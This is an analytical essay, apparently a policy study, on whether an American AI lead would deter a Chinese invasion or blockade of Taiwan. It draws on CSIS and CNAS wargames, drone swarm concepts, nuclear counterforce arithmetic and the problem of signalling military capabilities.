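Tokyo decides whether American forces can use Japanese bases. American fighters need those bases because Guam, the nearest large base on American territory, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Long-range autonomous aircraft might one day do some of the fighters' work from further away, so an AI lead could reduce this dependence, but only after the aircraft had been built in large numbers.

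Technology could change the supply of anti-ship missiles more than it could change the other conditions. In every run of the base scenario, the United States used all of its roughly 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles within the first week. It also had about 3,650 JASSM-ERs, a related missile designed to hit targets on land. The base scenario assumed that the JASSM-ER could also hit moving ships to some extent. When the designers removed that ability, American forces sank the invasion fleet more slowly and lost more aircraft, because they had to rely on shorter-range weapons.

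In one optimistic run, the United States had superior pilots and superior stealth fighters, but neither had much effect, which was surprising. There was little fighting in the air because American aircraft fired their missiles from long range. About 90 per cent of the American, Japanese and Taiwanese aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles, and better fighters are just as vulnerable there.

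### Where AI could help to stop a landing

A rough product shows where AI would enter the fight against the fleet:

hits on ships = missiles in stock × share fired in time × share that hit

AI could probably raise the last term, the hit rate, soonest. At the base scenario's rate of 5.6 per cent, 450 missiles would score about 25 hits. When the designers assumed that ship defences worked badly, they raised the rate to 25 per cent, which would give about 112 hits. This was one of the two changes that helped the defenders most, although it weakened American ships' defences too. Software that timed missiles to arrive together, picked out weak points in a ship's defences or resisted jamming would also raise the hit rate.

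A rate of 25 per cent is plausible. In past attacks on ships whose crews were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles (27 per cent) hit, so the CSIS base scenario may overstate how effective both fleets' defences are. Ordinary uncertainty about existing weapons could therefore change the result as much as a large improvement from AI would.

The JASSM-ER supports the advocates' case even more strongly. It recognises its target in an infrared image, and whether it can hit a moving ship may depend largely on its software. If its sensor and computer were good enough to run a better recognition program, the United States could turn thousands of existing missiles into useful anti-ship weapons without building a new factory. An AI lead that produced such a program could matter within months.

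The invasion fleet may be fairly easy to find, because the troop carriers have to cross a known stretch of water and then anchor off the beaches for days while they unload. AI can combine satellite images, radar and sonar to track ships across an ocean, which would be valuable against Chinese submarines and warships east of Taiwan. It is harder to tell loaded ships from empty ones, escorts and decoys, so that scarce missiles go to the most important targets. AI could help with that too, as long as the sensors kept working. The CSIS rules let both sides jam and dazzle each other's satellites from the start.

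Cheap drones could supplement the missiles. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the region, has a concept called "Hellscape", in which thousands of air, surface and underwater drones would attack an invasion force. He said in 2024 that he wanted to make life miserable for the PLA for a month while the rest of his forces got ready. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he still planned to use large numbers of low-cost drones against an invasion.

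The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, has studied the idea in the most detail. Its *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) draws on a companion study of Ukraine, which found that drones had so far changed existing ways of fighting without revolutionising war. CNAS also ran a tabletop exercise, a simpler, discussion-based game. CNAS (2024) stressed that geography mattered a great deal, because the strait is too wide for most of the small drones that soldiers use in Ukraine. American forces would need long-range drones, and Taipei Times (2024) reported that CNAS wanted many "good enough" ones to find and strike targets, and fewer stealthy ones.

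Taiwan could use simpler drones, since the enemy would be coming to it. CNAS recommended that Taiwan build large numbers of them and invest in "autonomous terminal guidance", according to USNI News' *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (2024). This guidance lets a drone steer itself onto a ship after jamming cuts its link to the operator. It requires AI well short of superintelligence, and it removes one of the main defences against drones. More capable AI could let a group of drones share what they see and divide up the targets, which is the software problem that troubled Replicator.

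In February 2026 CNAS proposed that Taiwan use thousands of drones alongside conventional weapons against the PLA while it is crossing and landing, when it is most vulnerable (Breaking Defense, *Taiwan should create drone swarm asymmetric hellscape to blunt Chinese invasion*, 2026). Fang (2026) explains in *Taiwan should adopt hellscape drone strategy to deter China's invasion* that Taiwan should concentrate on surviving the opening bombardment instead of trying to blunt it. The stated aim is to make an invasion prohibitively costly, which is a lower bar than making it impossible. CNAS does not assume that Taiwan would have better AI than China.

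Kallenborn (2023), in *Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations*, wrote that wargames by RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, suggest drone swarms could be decisive. CNAS is more cautious about the drones used in Ukraine. Both could be right, because a swarm that coordinates itself would be a different weapon from thousands of individually piloted drones. The size of the explosive also matters. Ukrainian drone boats carrying hundreds of kilograms of explosives have sunk Russian warships, but a small flying drone is more likely to damage a large ferry's bridge than to sink the ferry.

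An AI lead might depart furthest from CSIS's assumptions in cyber attack. CSIS made cyber effects "significant but not magical". The United States could cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce the troops and supplies China could ship by 20 per cent, but only for one turn, which represented three or four days. In an optimistic run, CSIS cut China's amphibious capacity by 30 per cent for the whole game to represent poor PLA skills, and judged this one of the most helpful changes for the defenders. An AI that could keep Chinese ports and logistics networks disrupted for weeks could therefore change the battle. The PLA would try to restore its systems or go back to radios and paper, and nobody knows how well it would manage.

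AI could also speed up weapons production and so increase the stock of missiles, the first term in the product. This might have the largest effect of all, but it is slow for the reasons in the previous section. Congress could also increase the stock without AI by buying more anti-ship missiles, which was CSIS's top procurement recommendation.

### Bases, distance and Chinese drones

Most of these uses of AI help American weapons hit Chinese ships, but do less to protect the bases those weapons are launched from. *Cratering Effects*, a study by the Stimson Center think tank, modelled repeated Chinese missile attacks on runways in Japan, Guam and elsewhere in the Pacific. According to its abstract, the attacks could stop American fighters from flying from Japan for about the first 12 days of a war. Runways there could stay closed for more than a month to the tanker aircraft that refuel the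 fighters. Without tankers, many fighters cannot reach the strait and get back.

AI could direct interceptors more efficiently or help engineers decide which craters to fill first, but a base that has run out of interceptors can't shoot down missiles, however good its software is. Some of the most useful remedies are much simpler. CSIS estimated that 400 hardened aircraft shelters would cost $2.4 billion. Spreading aircraft across civilian airports, parked far enough apart that one missile could not destroy several, would quickly use up China's missiles. In a CNAS game for a congressional committee, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick found that wide dispersal and advanced base defences helped US forces limit their losses, although China still landed more than 30,000 troops in three days.

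China could also use many of the same technologies. CNA (2025), a research group that works for the US Navy, warned that the PLA could launch drone swarms from land, sea or air against American ships, and that PLA researchers study American defence publications for weaknesses in US drones. CNAS (2025) concluded that the United States was unprepared to defend itself against drones. A lead in AI might make each American drone better, but China has a larger drone industry and could make up some of the difference with numbers. China's AI, even if it trailed, might also be good enough to guide a drone into a parked aircraft.

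### Why a blockade is harder to defeat

In a blockade, unlike an invasion, Taiwan is the side that depends on ships getting through. It needs a steady flow of tankers and cargo ships, and China only has to stop them. Long-range missiles, drones and good sensors make any large ship easier to sink, so the technology that helps most against a landing could also help China enforce a blockade.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 wargames that CSIS ran on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. China had four levels of escalation: boarding merchant ships with coastguard vessels, using mines and submarines, attacking ships openly, and widening the war. Taiwan and the United States also had four, ranging from Taiwan fighting only close to its coast to American attacks on mainland China. The designers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games to study each combination separately, and let the players escalate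 as they liked in the other five.

Fuel was Taiwan's main weakness. Without new shipments, natural gas ran out in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. Electricity output could fall to 20 per cent of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). That would include the chip factories that supply the American AI industry.

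In the wargames, Taiwan could defeat a Chinese blockade without American forces if China used only coastguard ships. It needed American forces if China used submarines and mines. Without them, China sank 40 per cent of inbound ships, even when Taiwan had as many American munitions as it could get. When the United States joined in, escorted convoys usually kept the island supplied, but often with huge losses.

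AI could help with some of the problems a blockade would create. Underwater drones might find mines faster, better sonar analysis might expose submarines, and AI might help Taiwan ration electricity and route ships. But it could not replace the missing gas or make a commercial shipping company send a tanker into a war zone. The defenders would also have to succeed week after week, whereas they could defeat an invasion by sinking one fleet.

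Better weapons would help even less against gradual coercion, because they would not make the United States more willing to fire first over a few ship inspections. They would also struggle to save an outlying island such as Kinmen, which is within about ten kilometres of the mainland. American drones would have very little time to prevent a landing there, though they might inflict losses on the Chinese garrison afterwards.

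The advocates can reply that Beijing might not risk a blockade if it knew it would lose the general war that could follow. A blockade grew into such a war in two of the five games in which players could escalate freely. Cancian found that American bombers and submarines already did devastating damage to Chinese forces at the higher levels of escalation, and that China could not blockade Taiwan without risking serious losses. A US lead in AI that made these attacks more effective would strengthen this deterrent. But Washington would still have to choose to escalate from a blockade to a major war, and Beijing might doubt that it would.

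### How much would a lead lower China's chances?

In the first section's inequality, p stood for Beijing's estimate of its chance of success. For an invasion, the wargames suggest splitting it in two:

p = q × p(with US) + (1 − q) × p(without US)

Here q is the chance that the United States enters promptly and can use its bases in Japan. In the CSIS games, China never won outright when those conditions held, and it won the one run in which Taiwan fought alone. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing puts q at 70 per cent, and its chance of winning at 10 per cent against the United States and 95 per cent against Taiwan alone. Its overall chance of winning is then about 36 per cent.

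If an AI lead cut China's chance of success against US intervention from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, its overall chance of success would fall only to 29 per cent. Convincing Beijing that the United States was 90 per cent likely to intervene would reduce the overall figure to 19 per cent, even without an AI lead. The lead mainly reduces China's chances if the United States fights, when China already expects to do badly, so it can't make an invasion look hopeless while Beijing thinks there is a fair chance that the United States will stay out.

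A lead could have a larger effect if it also helped Taiwan to fight alone. If American AI and a large stock of Taiwanese drones cut China's chance in that case from 95 to 50 per cent, its overall chance would fall to about 16 per cent. That would take a great improvement. In the run without American help, Taiwan's shore-based missiles sank 17 amphibious ships before they ran out or China destroyed them, while the combined forces in the base scenario sank an average of 86. The drones would also have to be on the island before the war, because China could cut it off for weeks or months.

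A lead might also raise q by reducing US losses in an intervention, but the games suggest that better attack weapons would not be enough. Even under optimistic assumptions, with the invasion fleet crippled in three days, the United States lost an average of 200 aircraft and eight ships. A Chinese leader who expected Washington to give up after such losses might still see a chance of success. To make an attack look hopeless, the United States would therefore have to protect its own bases and ships as well as sink Chinese ships. CSIS excluded nuclear weapons from both its invasion and blockade games, so a Chinese player who was losing could not threaten to use them.

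## Could an AI lead disarm China's nuclear forces?

China's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, limits what the United States can achieve through military superiority. An AI lead could still help US forces defeat a landing, because they could sink an invasion fleet without attacking China's nuclear missiles. But if China were losing, its government could threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the United States stopped fighting. The US president would then have to decide whether defending Taiwan was worth risking a nuclear attack on American cities.

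Beijing can also count on that threat before a war. However good American AI is, the threat lowers q, the chance that the United States enters promptly. The strongest version of the claim is that China could not hope to get its way by any kind of war. That version therefore holds only if the United States can destroy China's nuclear forces before China can use them, which strategists call a counterforce attack.

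Even a small nuclear arsenal gives a lot of protection. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, cites North Korea as an example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The country has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A small arsenal would also give this protection against an opponent that AI had made vastly richer and better armed.

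Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make it possible to disarm an adversary's nuclear forces. In his account, better sensors and analysis would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would get behind enemy lines to sabotage the weapons and attack their commanders, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He does not estimate how well these methods would have to work.

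### What the United States would have to destroy

Official and independent estimates of China's arsenal are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence of its size than it seems. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) put the arsenal in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 620, but could match the Pentagon's number only by assuming that China had produced as many as 160 warheads for its new missile silos.

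The growth of China's arsenal seems to have slowed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China added only about 20 warheads during 2025. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) points out that China would have to build them several times faster to reach 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700.

Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) is detailed enough to sort China's nuclear forces by how an attacker would have to find them. China has probably made about 19 more warheads for missiles that are not yet in service.

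| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| DF-26 regional missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |

The silos are easy to find in commercial satellite images. Since 2020, China has built 320 of them, spaced about three kilometres apart, in three desert fields beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 of these contain missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial images. An attacker who could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to hit them all. Hitting each of China's 343 silos with two nuclear warheads would use nearly 700 of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has ready for use.

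The submarines are the weakest part of the force. By one estimate, the early boats of this class were about 100 times as loud as the stealthiest Russian or American ones, though the newer boats are probably quieter. Usually only one or two are at sea, and on 8 March 2026 satellite images showed all six in port or at a shipyard. AI that made submarines easy to find would therefore help less against China today than against Russia. Most of the difficulty in disarming China comes from its 132 truck-mounted intercontinental missiles, which can drive between tunnels, garrisons and launch sites across a very large country.

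China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and Korda think it might have up to 34 deployed with its forces. The United States would therefore have its best chance of a disarming strike in peacetime, when it would face far fewer urgent targets than the table suggests but also have the least reason to attack. A war over Taiwan would probably follow weeks of visible preparation, and China plans to raise its nuclear alert in stages during a crisis, so it would have time to fit the warheads and send the trucks out.

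China is also working towards what it calls "early warning counterstrike", usually called launch on warning in English. Satellites and radars would detect an incoming attack, and China would fire its missiles before the attack destroyed them. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered it to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. If China could reliably launch on warning, the United States would have to destroy the missiles without warning, or blind the warning system first, to disarm China.

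### How technology has helped the attacker

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. States protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening and that better sensors are undermining concealment. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance by 2017.

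Lieber and Press argue that a nuclear arsenal's survival depends on a continuing contest between hiders and seekers, and that the seekers have been gaining, though they don't claim that every arsenal is already vulnerable. They wrote before the current generation of AI, but AI fits their argument well. Radar satellites, drones and listening devices produce far more data than analysts can study. Software could pick out a launcher in that data, compare sightings from different sensors and predict where the launcher was going.

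Their detailed example of hunting mobile missiles was North Korea. China has about 80 times the area, strong air defences, and weapons that could attack the satellites doing the searching. A launcher could also move after being spotted. A warhead from a submarine might take 15 minutes to arrive, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometres by then, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep the truck in view and steer the weapon in flight, or already have a weapon waiting nearby. It would have to do this for every launcher at nearly the same moment, because any crew that heard of the attack in time might fire.

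An attack on the command system might avoid the need to hit every launcher. Only China's Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, so cutting its links to the missile brigades might stop them from firing. The US Department of Defense describes a vast network of dedicated military fibre-optic cable across the mainland. Cable is harder to reach from outside than radio, but mobile launchers in the field would probably need some radio contact. Fearon argues that a cyber attack would cut the links only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before China restored its communications. China could also allow local commanders to fire if they lost contact with Beijing. That would defeat the attack but greatly raise the risk of a launch nobody in Beijing had ordered.

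### The chance that nothing survives

If the attacker destroys each of n launchers with probability k, and each success or failure is independent of the others, then

P(none survives) = kⁿ

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each one. For the 132 truck-mounted intercontinental missiles in the table, a 99 per cent chance against each gives only a 27 per cent chance of destroying them all, and the attacker would also have to deal with the silos and submarines.

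Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 99 per cent would be a great technical achievement. It would cut the average number of survivors among 100 launchers from ten to one. But one launcher may carry up to three warheads, each many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Few presidents would accept a 63 per cent chance of at least one launcher surviving if the purpose was to keep China out of Taiwan.

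Missile defence could intercept the few missiles that survived. A defence that 100 missiles would overwhelm might cope with one or two, and Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that American defences would be most useful in this role. Suppose each surviving launcher fires all its warheads and the defence stops each warhead independently.

| Chance of destroying each of 100 launchers | Share of warheads intercepted | Chance that none lands, one warhead per launcher | Chance that none lands, three per launcher |
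|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| 99% | 50% | 61% | 42% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

A 90 per cent defence therefore has the same effect as a tenfold reduction in surviving launchers, provided that each carries one warhead. China can undo much of the gain by putting more warheads on each missile, as it has with the DF-41, or by adding decoys. The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and it built them to counter North Korea. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would remove the limit on the number of interceptors, but the interceptors would still have to distinguish warheads from decoys.

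### When failures share a cause

Failures in a real attack would not be independent, which partly helps the advocates' case. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a decoy that fools the American tracking software, in which case half of the 100 launchers survive. Otherwise, the attack destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.99 per cent. Across both cases, the attack destroys an average of about 95 per cent of the launchers. An attack with that average would destroy all 100 less than 1 per cent of the time if failures were independent, but here it does so about 89 per cent of the time.

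So simple multiplication can make a disarming strike look less likely to succeed than it is. But if the decoy works, about 50 launchers survive instead of one or two. Building more of the same weapons would not help, because the same decoy would fool them all. However many interceptors or drones the robot factories produced, the chance of complete success could not rise above 90 per cent until someone solved the decoy problem, and the United States might not know it existed.

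Sending more of the mouse-sized drones also makes it more likely that China finds one. Suppose the United States sends a million of them into China, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being found before the attack. The chance that China finds none is again about 37 per cent. A single drone captured beside a missile garage could reveal the plan and put the whole force on alert. The United States could reduce this risk by sending fewer drones, but then each would have to be more reliable.

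### Would AI end mutual deterrence?

Fearon doubts that AI could make any country confident enough to attack. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole strike against a real opponent. A simulation would depend on assumptions about Chinese forces that its designers could not check. Even if a superintelligent system forecast a 99 per cent chance of success, its users would have no record of past disarming strikes to judge the forecast against.

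A president might trust a system that had already been right about many other difficult things. But success at designing drugs or aircraft would be weak evidence about this task, because engineers can test a drug or an aircraft and correct their mistakes. The Chinese military would also be trying to deceive the system.

Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining data from many sensors to find every hidden weapon may be beyond any computer, because the problem grows so quickly as the defender adds decoys. That limit would apply even to a superintelligence. But Geist's argument concerns guaranteed solutions to the general problem, and an attacker might succeed with a good approximation against one particular force.

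Finally, China could adopt countermeasures, such as adding decoys, randomizing its launchers' movements, and isolating its command computers more thoroughly from other networks. If it believed submarines could no longer hide in the ocean, it could put missile submarines in a large inland lake. A very good American missile defence might lead it to build nuclear torpedoes or smuggle small nuclear weapons into American cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

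How reassuring this is depends on timing. A country can start moving its trucks unpredictably tomorrow, but new submarines and command networks take years to build. If American capability arrived as suddenly as Aschenbrenner expects, China might be dangerously vulnerable until its remedies were ready. But the United States would also need time to build and deploy its sensors, drones and interceptors, and China could watch much of that happening. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China can hide them in tunnels and mountains. Their judgement is about existing forces and doesn't rule out that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible, but it shows that American capabilities would have to improve greatly first.

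### What the fear of disarmament might do

A 37 per cent chance of destroying every launcher is far too low for Washington to rely on, but a Chinese leader who believed that figure would see a more than one-in-three chance of losing the whole deterrent. An American lead in AI could therefore frighten China long before it made an attack reliable enough for any US president to order.

Some Chinese researchers already worry that their country's nuclear arsenal might not survive an AI-guided American strike. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, some of which raise this worry. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.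 The investigation found no official Chinese statement of fear for the arsenal's survival and no proof that AI can already locate the missiles.

This fear might restrain Beijing. Leaders who thought they could lose their nuclear forces in a war would have a strong reason not to start one, and to keep any fight over Taiwan small. The fear raises C, the expected cost of war in the inequality from the first section. This is probably the best argument that a lead could deter China even if it didn't give the United States a reliable disarming strike.

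But the restraint works only if Beijing thinks its forces are safer when it holds back. It might doubt this in a crisis, and the obvious precautions are dangerous. Sending launchers into the countryside makes them harder to destroy, but American intelligence could mistake the move for preparation to fire. Launch on warning lets China fire its silo-based missiles before they are destroyed, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In 2026, two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of the danger that AI might amplify false data. An opponent with better AI would presumably be better at producing such data. Each side might then fear that the other was about to strike. Fearon thinks nuclear war is more likely to start from this mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned attack at a calm time.

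China could also respond over several years by building a larger arsenal. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s Nuclear Buildup* that the size and shape of China's force have depended on whom its leaders see as the main adversary, and that the present expansion is not a rush to match the United States. If so, an American attempt to gain the ability to disarm China would give it a reason to build more. At the 2025 estimate of 20 new warheads a year, China would add only 100 in five years, but it has the silos to expand much faster. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, fear of AI could also make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

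Kristensen and colleagues note that a larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders less worried about survival and so less likely to overreact. But it would also make China harder to disarm while the United States was still trying to develop the ability to do so. With 300 truck-mounted missiles instead of 132, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would leave about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all.

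### Could a war over Taiwan become nuclear by accident?

The United States could threaten China's nuclear forces without meaning to. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge concluded that a conventional American campaign would threaten a large part of China's nuclear arsenal, but not all of it. Beijing's beliefs about American intentions would matter even more. After days of attacks on its missiles, submarines, radars and command centres, Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington was trying to disarm it, or preparing to. It might then use a few nuclear weapons for military advantage or to force the United States to stop, despite its policy of never using them first.

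China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and it can reach Guam. The PLA has about 300 launchers, most of them probably for conventional attacks, and at least one brigade reportedly trains for both missions. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy DF-26s before the missiles hit runways and ships. They might destroy nuclear-armed ones in the process, and they might misread preparations for a conventional launch as the start of a nuclear attack.

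AI would make this problem worse in one respect, because software that can find a DF-26 truck in the mountains can probably be adapted to find the trucks that carry intercontinental missiles. Better sonar analysis finds both attack submarines and missile submarines. If the United States tried to deter an invasion by showing that it could find China's conventional forces, it could not easily avoid revealing that it could find the nuclear forces too. Beijing would have little reason to believe a promise to use the software only against conventional forces.

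Others expect Chinese nuclear restraint to hold. China has said since its first test in 1964 that it would not use nuclear weapons first, and it keeps most warheads separate from their missiles and under central control. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese experts for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found that Chinese strategists generally doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, and so saw little use in starting one. They were more confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, which might lead them, in a crisis, to take risks that frightened Washington.

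This evidence makes a deliberate early nuclear strike look unlikely, but it comes from a period when Chinese leaders could expect some of their missiles to survive. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit China's nuclear forces. They also quote a 2024 Pentagon judgement that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. The Pentagon has an interest in stressing Chinese threats, but both conditions are more plausible in a war in which AI was helping the United States win quickly and find missiles across China.

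China's nuclear forces have grown a good deal since Talmadge wrote, so a conventional campaign would now probably destroy a smaller share of them. An AI lead could reverse that gain in survivability, or convince Beijing that it had. Washington could reduce the danger of nuclear escalation by not attacking the DF-26 brigades and the missile submarines. But China would then be free to fire DF-26s at Guam, so the United States would give up part of the conventional advantage its AI was supposed to provide.

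## Would Beijing see the lead and believe in it?

Deterrence depends on Beijing's own estimate of its chance of success, which is p in the first section's inequality. American weapons that Beijing doesn't know about, or doesn't believe in, don't change that estimate. Henry Kissinger described deterrence as capability times will times belief (cited in Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*), so if belief is zero, there is no deterrence, however good the capability.

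Aschenbrenner's proposed deal relies on Chinese leaders knowing they can't win. They would have to learn this from American statements, from spying, or from watching what American models and weapons do, and any of these could mislead them.

### Why Washington can't simply tell Beijing

Governments often disagree about who would win a war because each knows things the other doesn't, such as its own war plans and how well its weapons work. Political scientists call this knowledge private information. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how it can prevent a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting.

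Suppose a dispute is worth 100 to each side and a war would cost each side 20. Washington correctly puts its chance of winning at 95 per cent, so it expects to gain 75 from a war. Beijing puts its own chance at 50 per cent and expects to gain 30. Together they want at least 105, and there is only 100 to share. If Beijing accepted the American estimate, it would expect to lose 15 by fighting, and many settlements would suit both sides. In general, no bargain is possible when

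p(US) + p(China) − 1 > combined cost of war ÷ value of the dispute

where each p is that side's estimate of its own chance of winning. So Chinese disbelief would undermine the American offer of terms from strength as well as deterrence itself.

Washington could in principle end the disagreement by showing Beijing its evidence, but Fearon argues that governments often don't do this because they have reasons to mislead each other. A weak country gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may gain by hiding its strength until a war begins. Beijing can therefore learn almost nothing from the mere announcement of a decisive lead, because if it gave way to such announcements, Washington would make them whether or not it had the lead.

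A signal is informative only if a weaker country would not want to send it, usually because it is expensive or dangerous. Building weapons and moving troops can meet that test, but most publicity about American AI doesn't, because it comes from companies that want customers and investors. One Chinese commentary on Claude Mythos Preview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, described a scenario in which Anthropic announces a dangerous new ability and then collects "protection money" from companies that want to be defended against it.

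The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how a real strength can go unrecognised. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies, and its leaders knew better than the Russians how much a decade of reform had improved the Japanese army. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about that army, and revealing the plan of attack to convince them could have ruined it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked. In a Taiwan crisis, China would be the side that might underestimate its opponent, and it would also be the side deciding whether to attack.

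### Show the weapon or keep it?

Most weapons still work after an opponent learns about them. Those that may not are what Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call clandestine capabilities. Their examples include reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles with cyber and electronic attacks. If the North Koreans knew which flaws these attacks exploited, they could repair them. A capability that stays secret can't deter anyone, and an opponent can easily dismiss a bare claim to have it. Proof is more convincing, but it also helps the opponent to defend itself. Roughly,

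deterrent effect = effect left after countermeasures × Beijing's belief in it

Suppose American malware would lower China's chance of a successful invasion by 20 percentage points. While the malware is secret, Beijing doesn't believe it exists, so it has no deterrent effect. If Washington proves that the malware works, Beijing will be certain that it does, but Chinese engineers might fix most of the flaws it exploits, and it would then lower the chance of success by only two points.

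The US Navy faced this choice in the 1960s, when it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept this ability secret because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed it, the Soviets responded, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argues that a state in a long peacetime rivalry may still reveal some capabilities. It is more likely to reveal one when it has, or could develop, another way to achieve the same effect, and when the opponent would struggle to respond. These conditions suggest that Washington could reveal some uses of AI much more safely than others.

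| Use of AI | What China could do after learning of it | How Washington could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in port and logistics networks | Close the flaws, perhaps within days | Shut something down, which gives the access away |
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | Quieten submarines, add decoys, vary routes | Tell Beijing where they had been |
| Better target recognition in existing missiles | Disguise ships or use decoys | Hit moving ships in a test |
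| Thousands of drones on Taiwan | Build jammers and interceptors | Let observers count them and watch exercises |

Malware is the hardest capability to reveal, although a new model could help soonest with cyber attacks. Proof that the United States could find China's mobile missiles would impress Beijing, but it would also suggest that Washington was preparing to disarm China.

AI may make it easier for Washington to prove it has a cyber capability without giving it all up. If Washington revealed one flaw in Chinese systems as proof, China could repair it and make the malware that exploits it useless, but the American model that found the flaw could look for others. How well this worked would depend on whether Chinese models could find and repair flaws as fast as American models found them.

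Washington could also reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false details about the technology. By 1988, the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. Holmes similarly recommends showing that a long-range anti-ship missile can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical data secret.

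Even a successful demonstration could make the United States look weaker than it is. States sometimes reveal secret weapons to compensate for weakness on the battlefield, according to CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*. If the United States suddenly revealed a new capability in a crisis, Beijing might conclude that US forces were short of missiles.

### Is there an equivalent of a nuclear test?

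A nuclear test is hard to hide and very hard to fake. The explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so other countries can estimate its size without trusting the government that set it off. Everyone also understands what the bomb would do to a city.

A lead in AI is harder to see. A missile with better software looks the same as one without it, so satellites could not detect the upgrade that might turn thousands of JASSM-ERs into useful anti-ship missiles. Holmes describes a similar problem from the Cold War, when American warships looked weaker than they were because they kept their missiles inside the hull, while Soviet ships looked formidable with missiles and antennae on deck.

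The closest thing to a public test so far was probably Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from general release but described what it had done, such as finding a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Engineers could wake up to find it had written a working attack overnight, according to CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*. Outside experts can check such claims once the software's makers fix the flaw. But skill with public software doesn't prove that American forces could break into a closed PLA network and keep China's ports disrupted for weeks.

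A military exercise would be closer to real combat. The United States could let Chinese crews watch from their ships as a swarm of drones sank a moving, defended target. The crews would still not know how much of the exercise was scripted or how many more drones the United States had.

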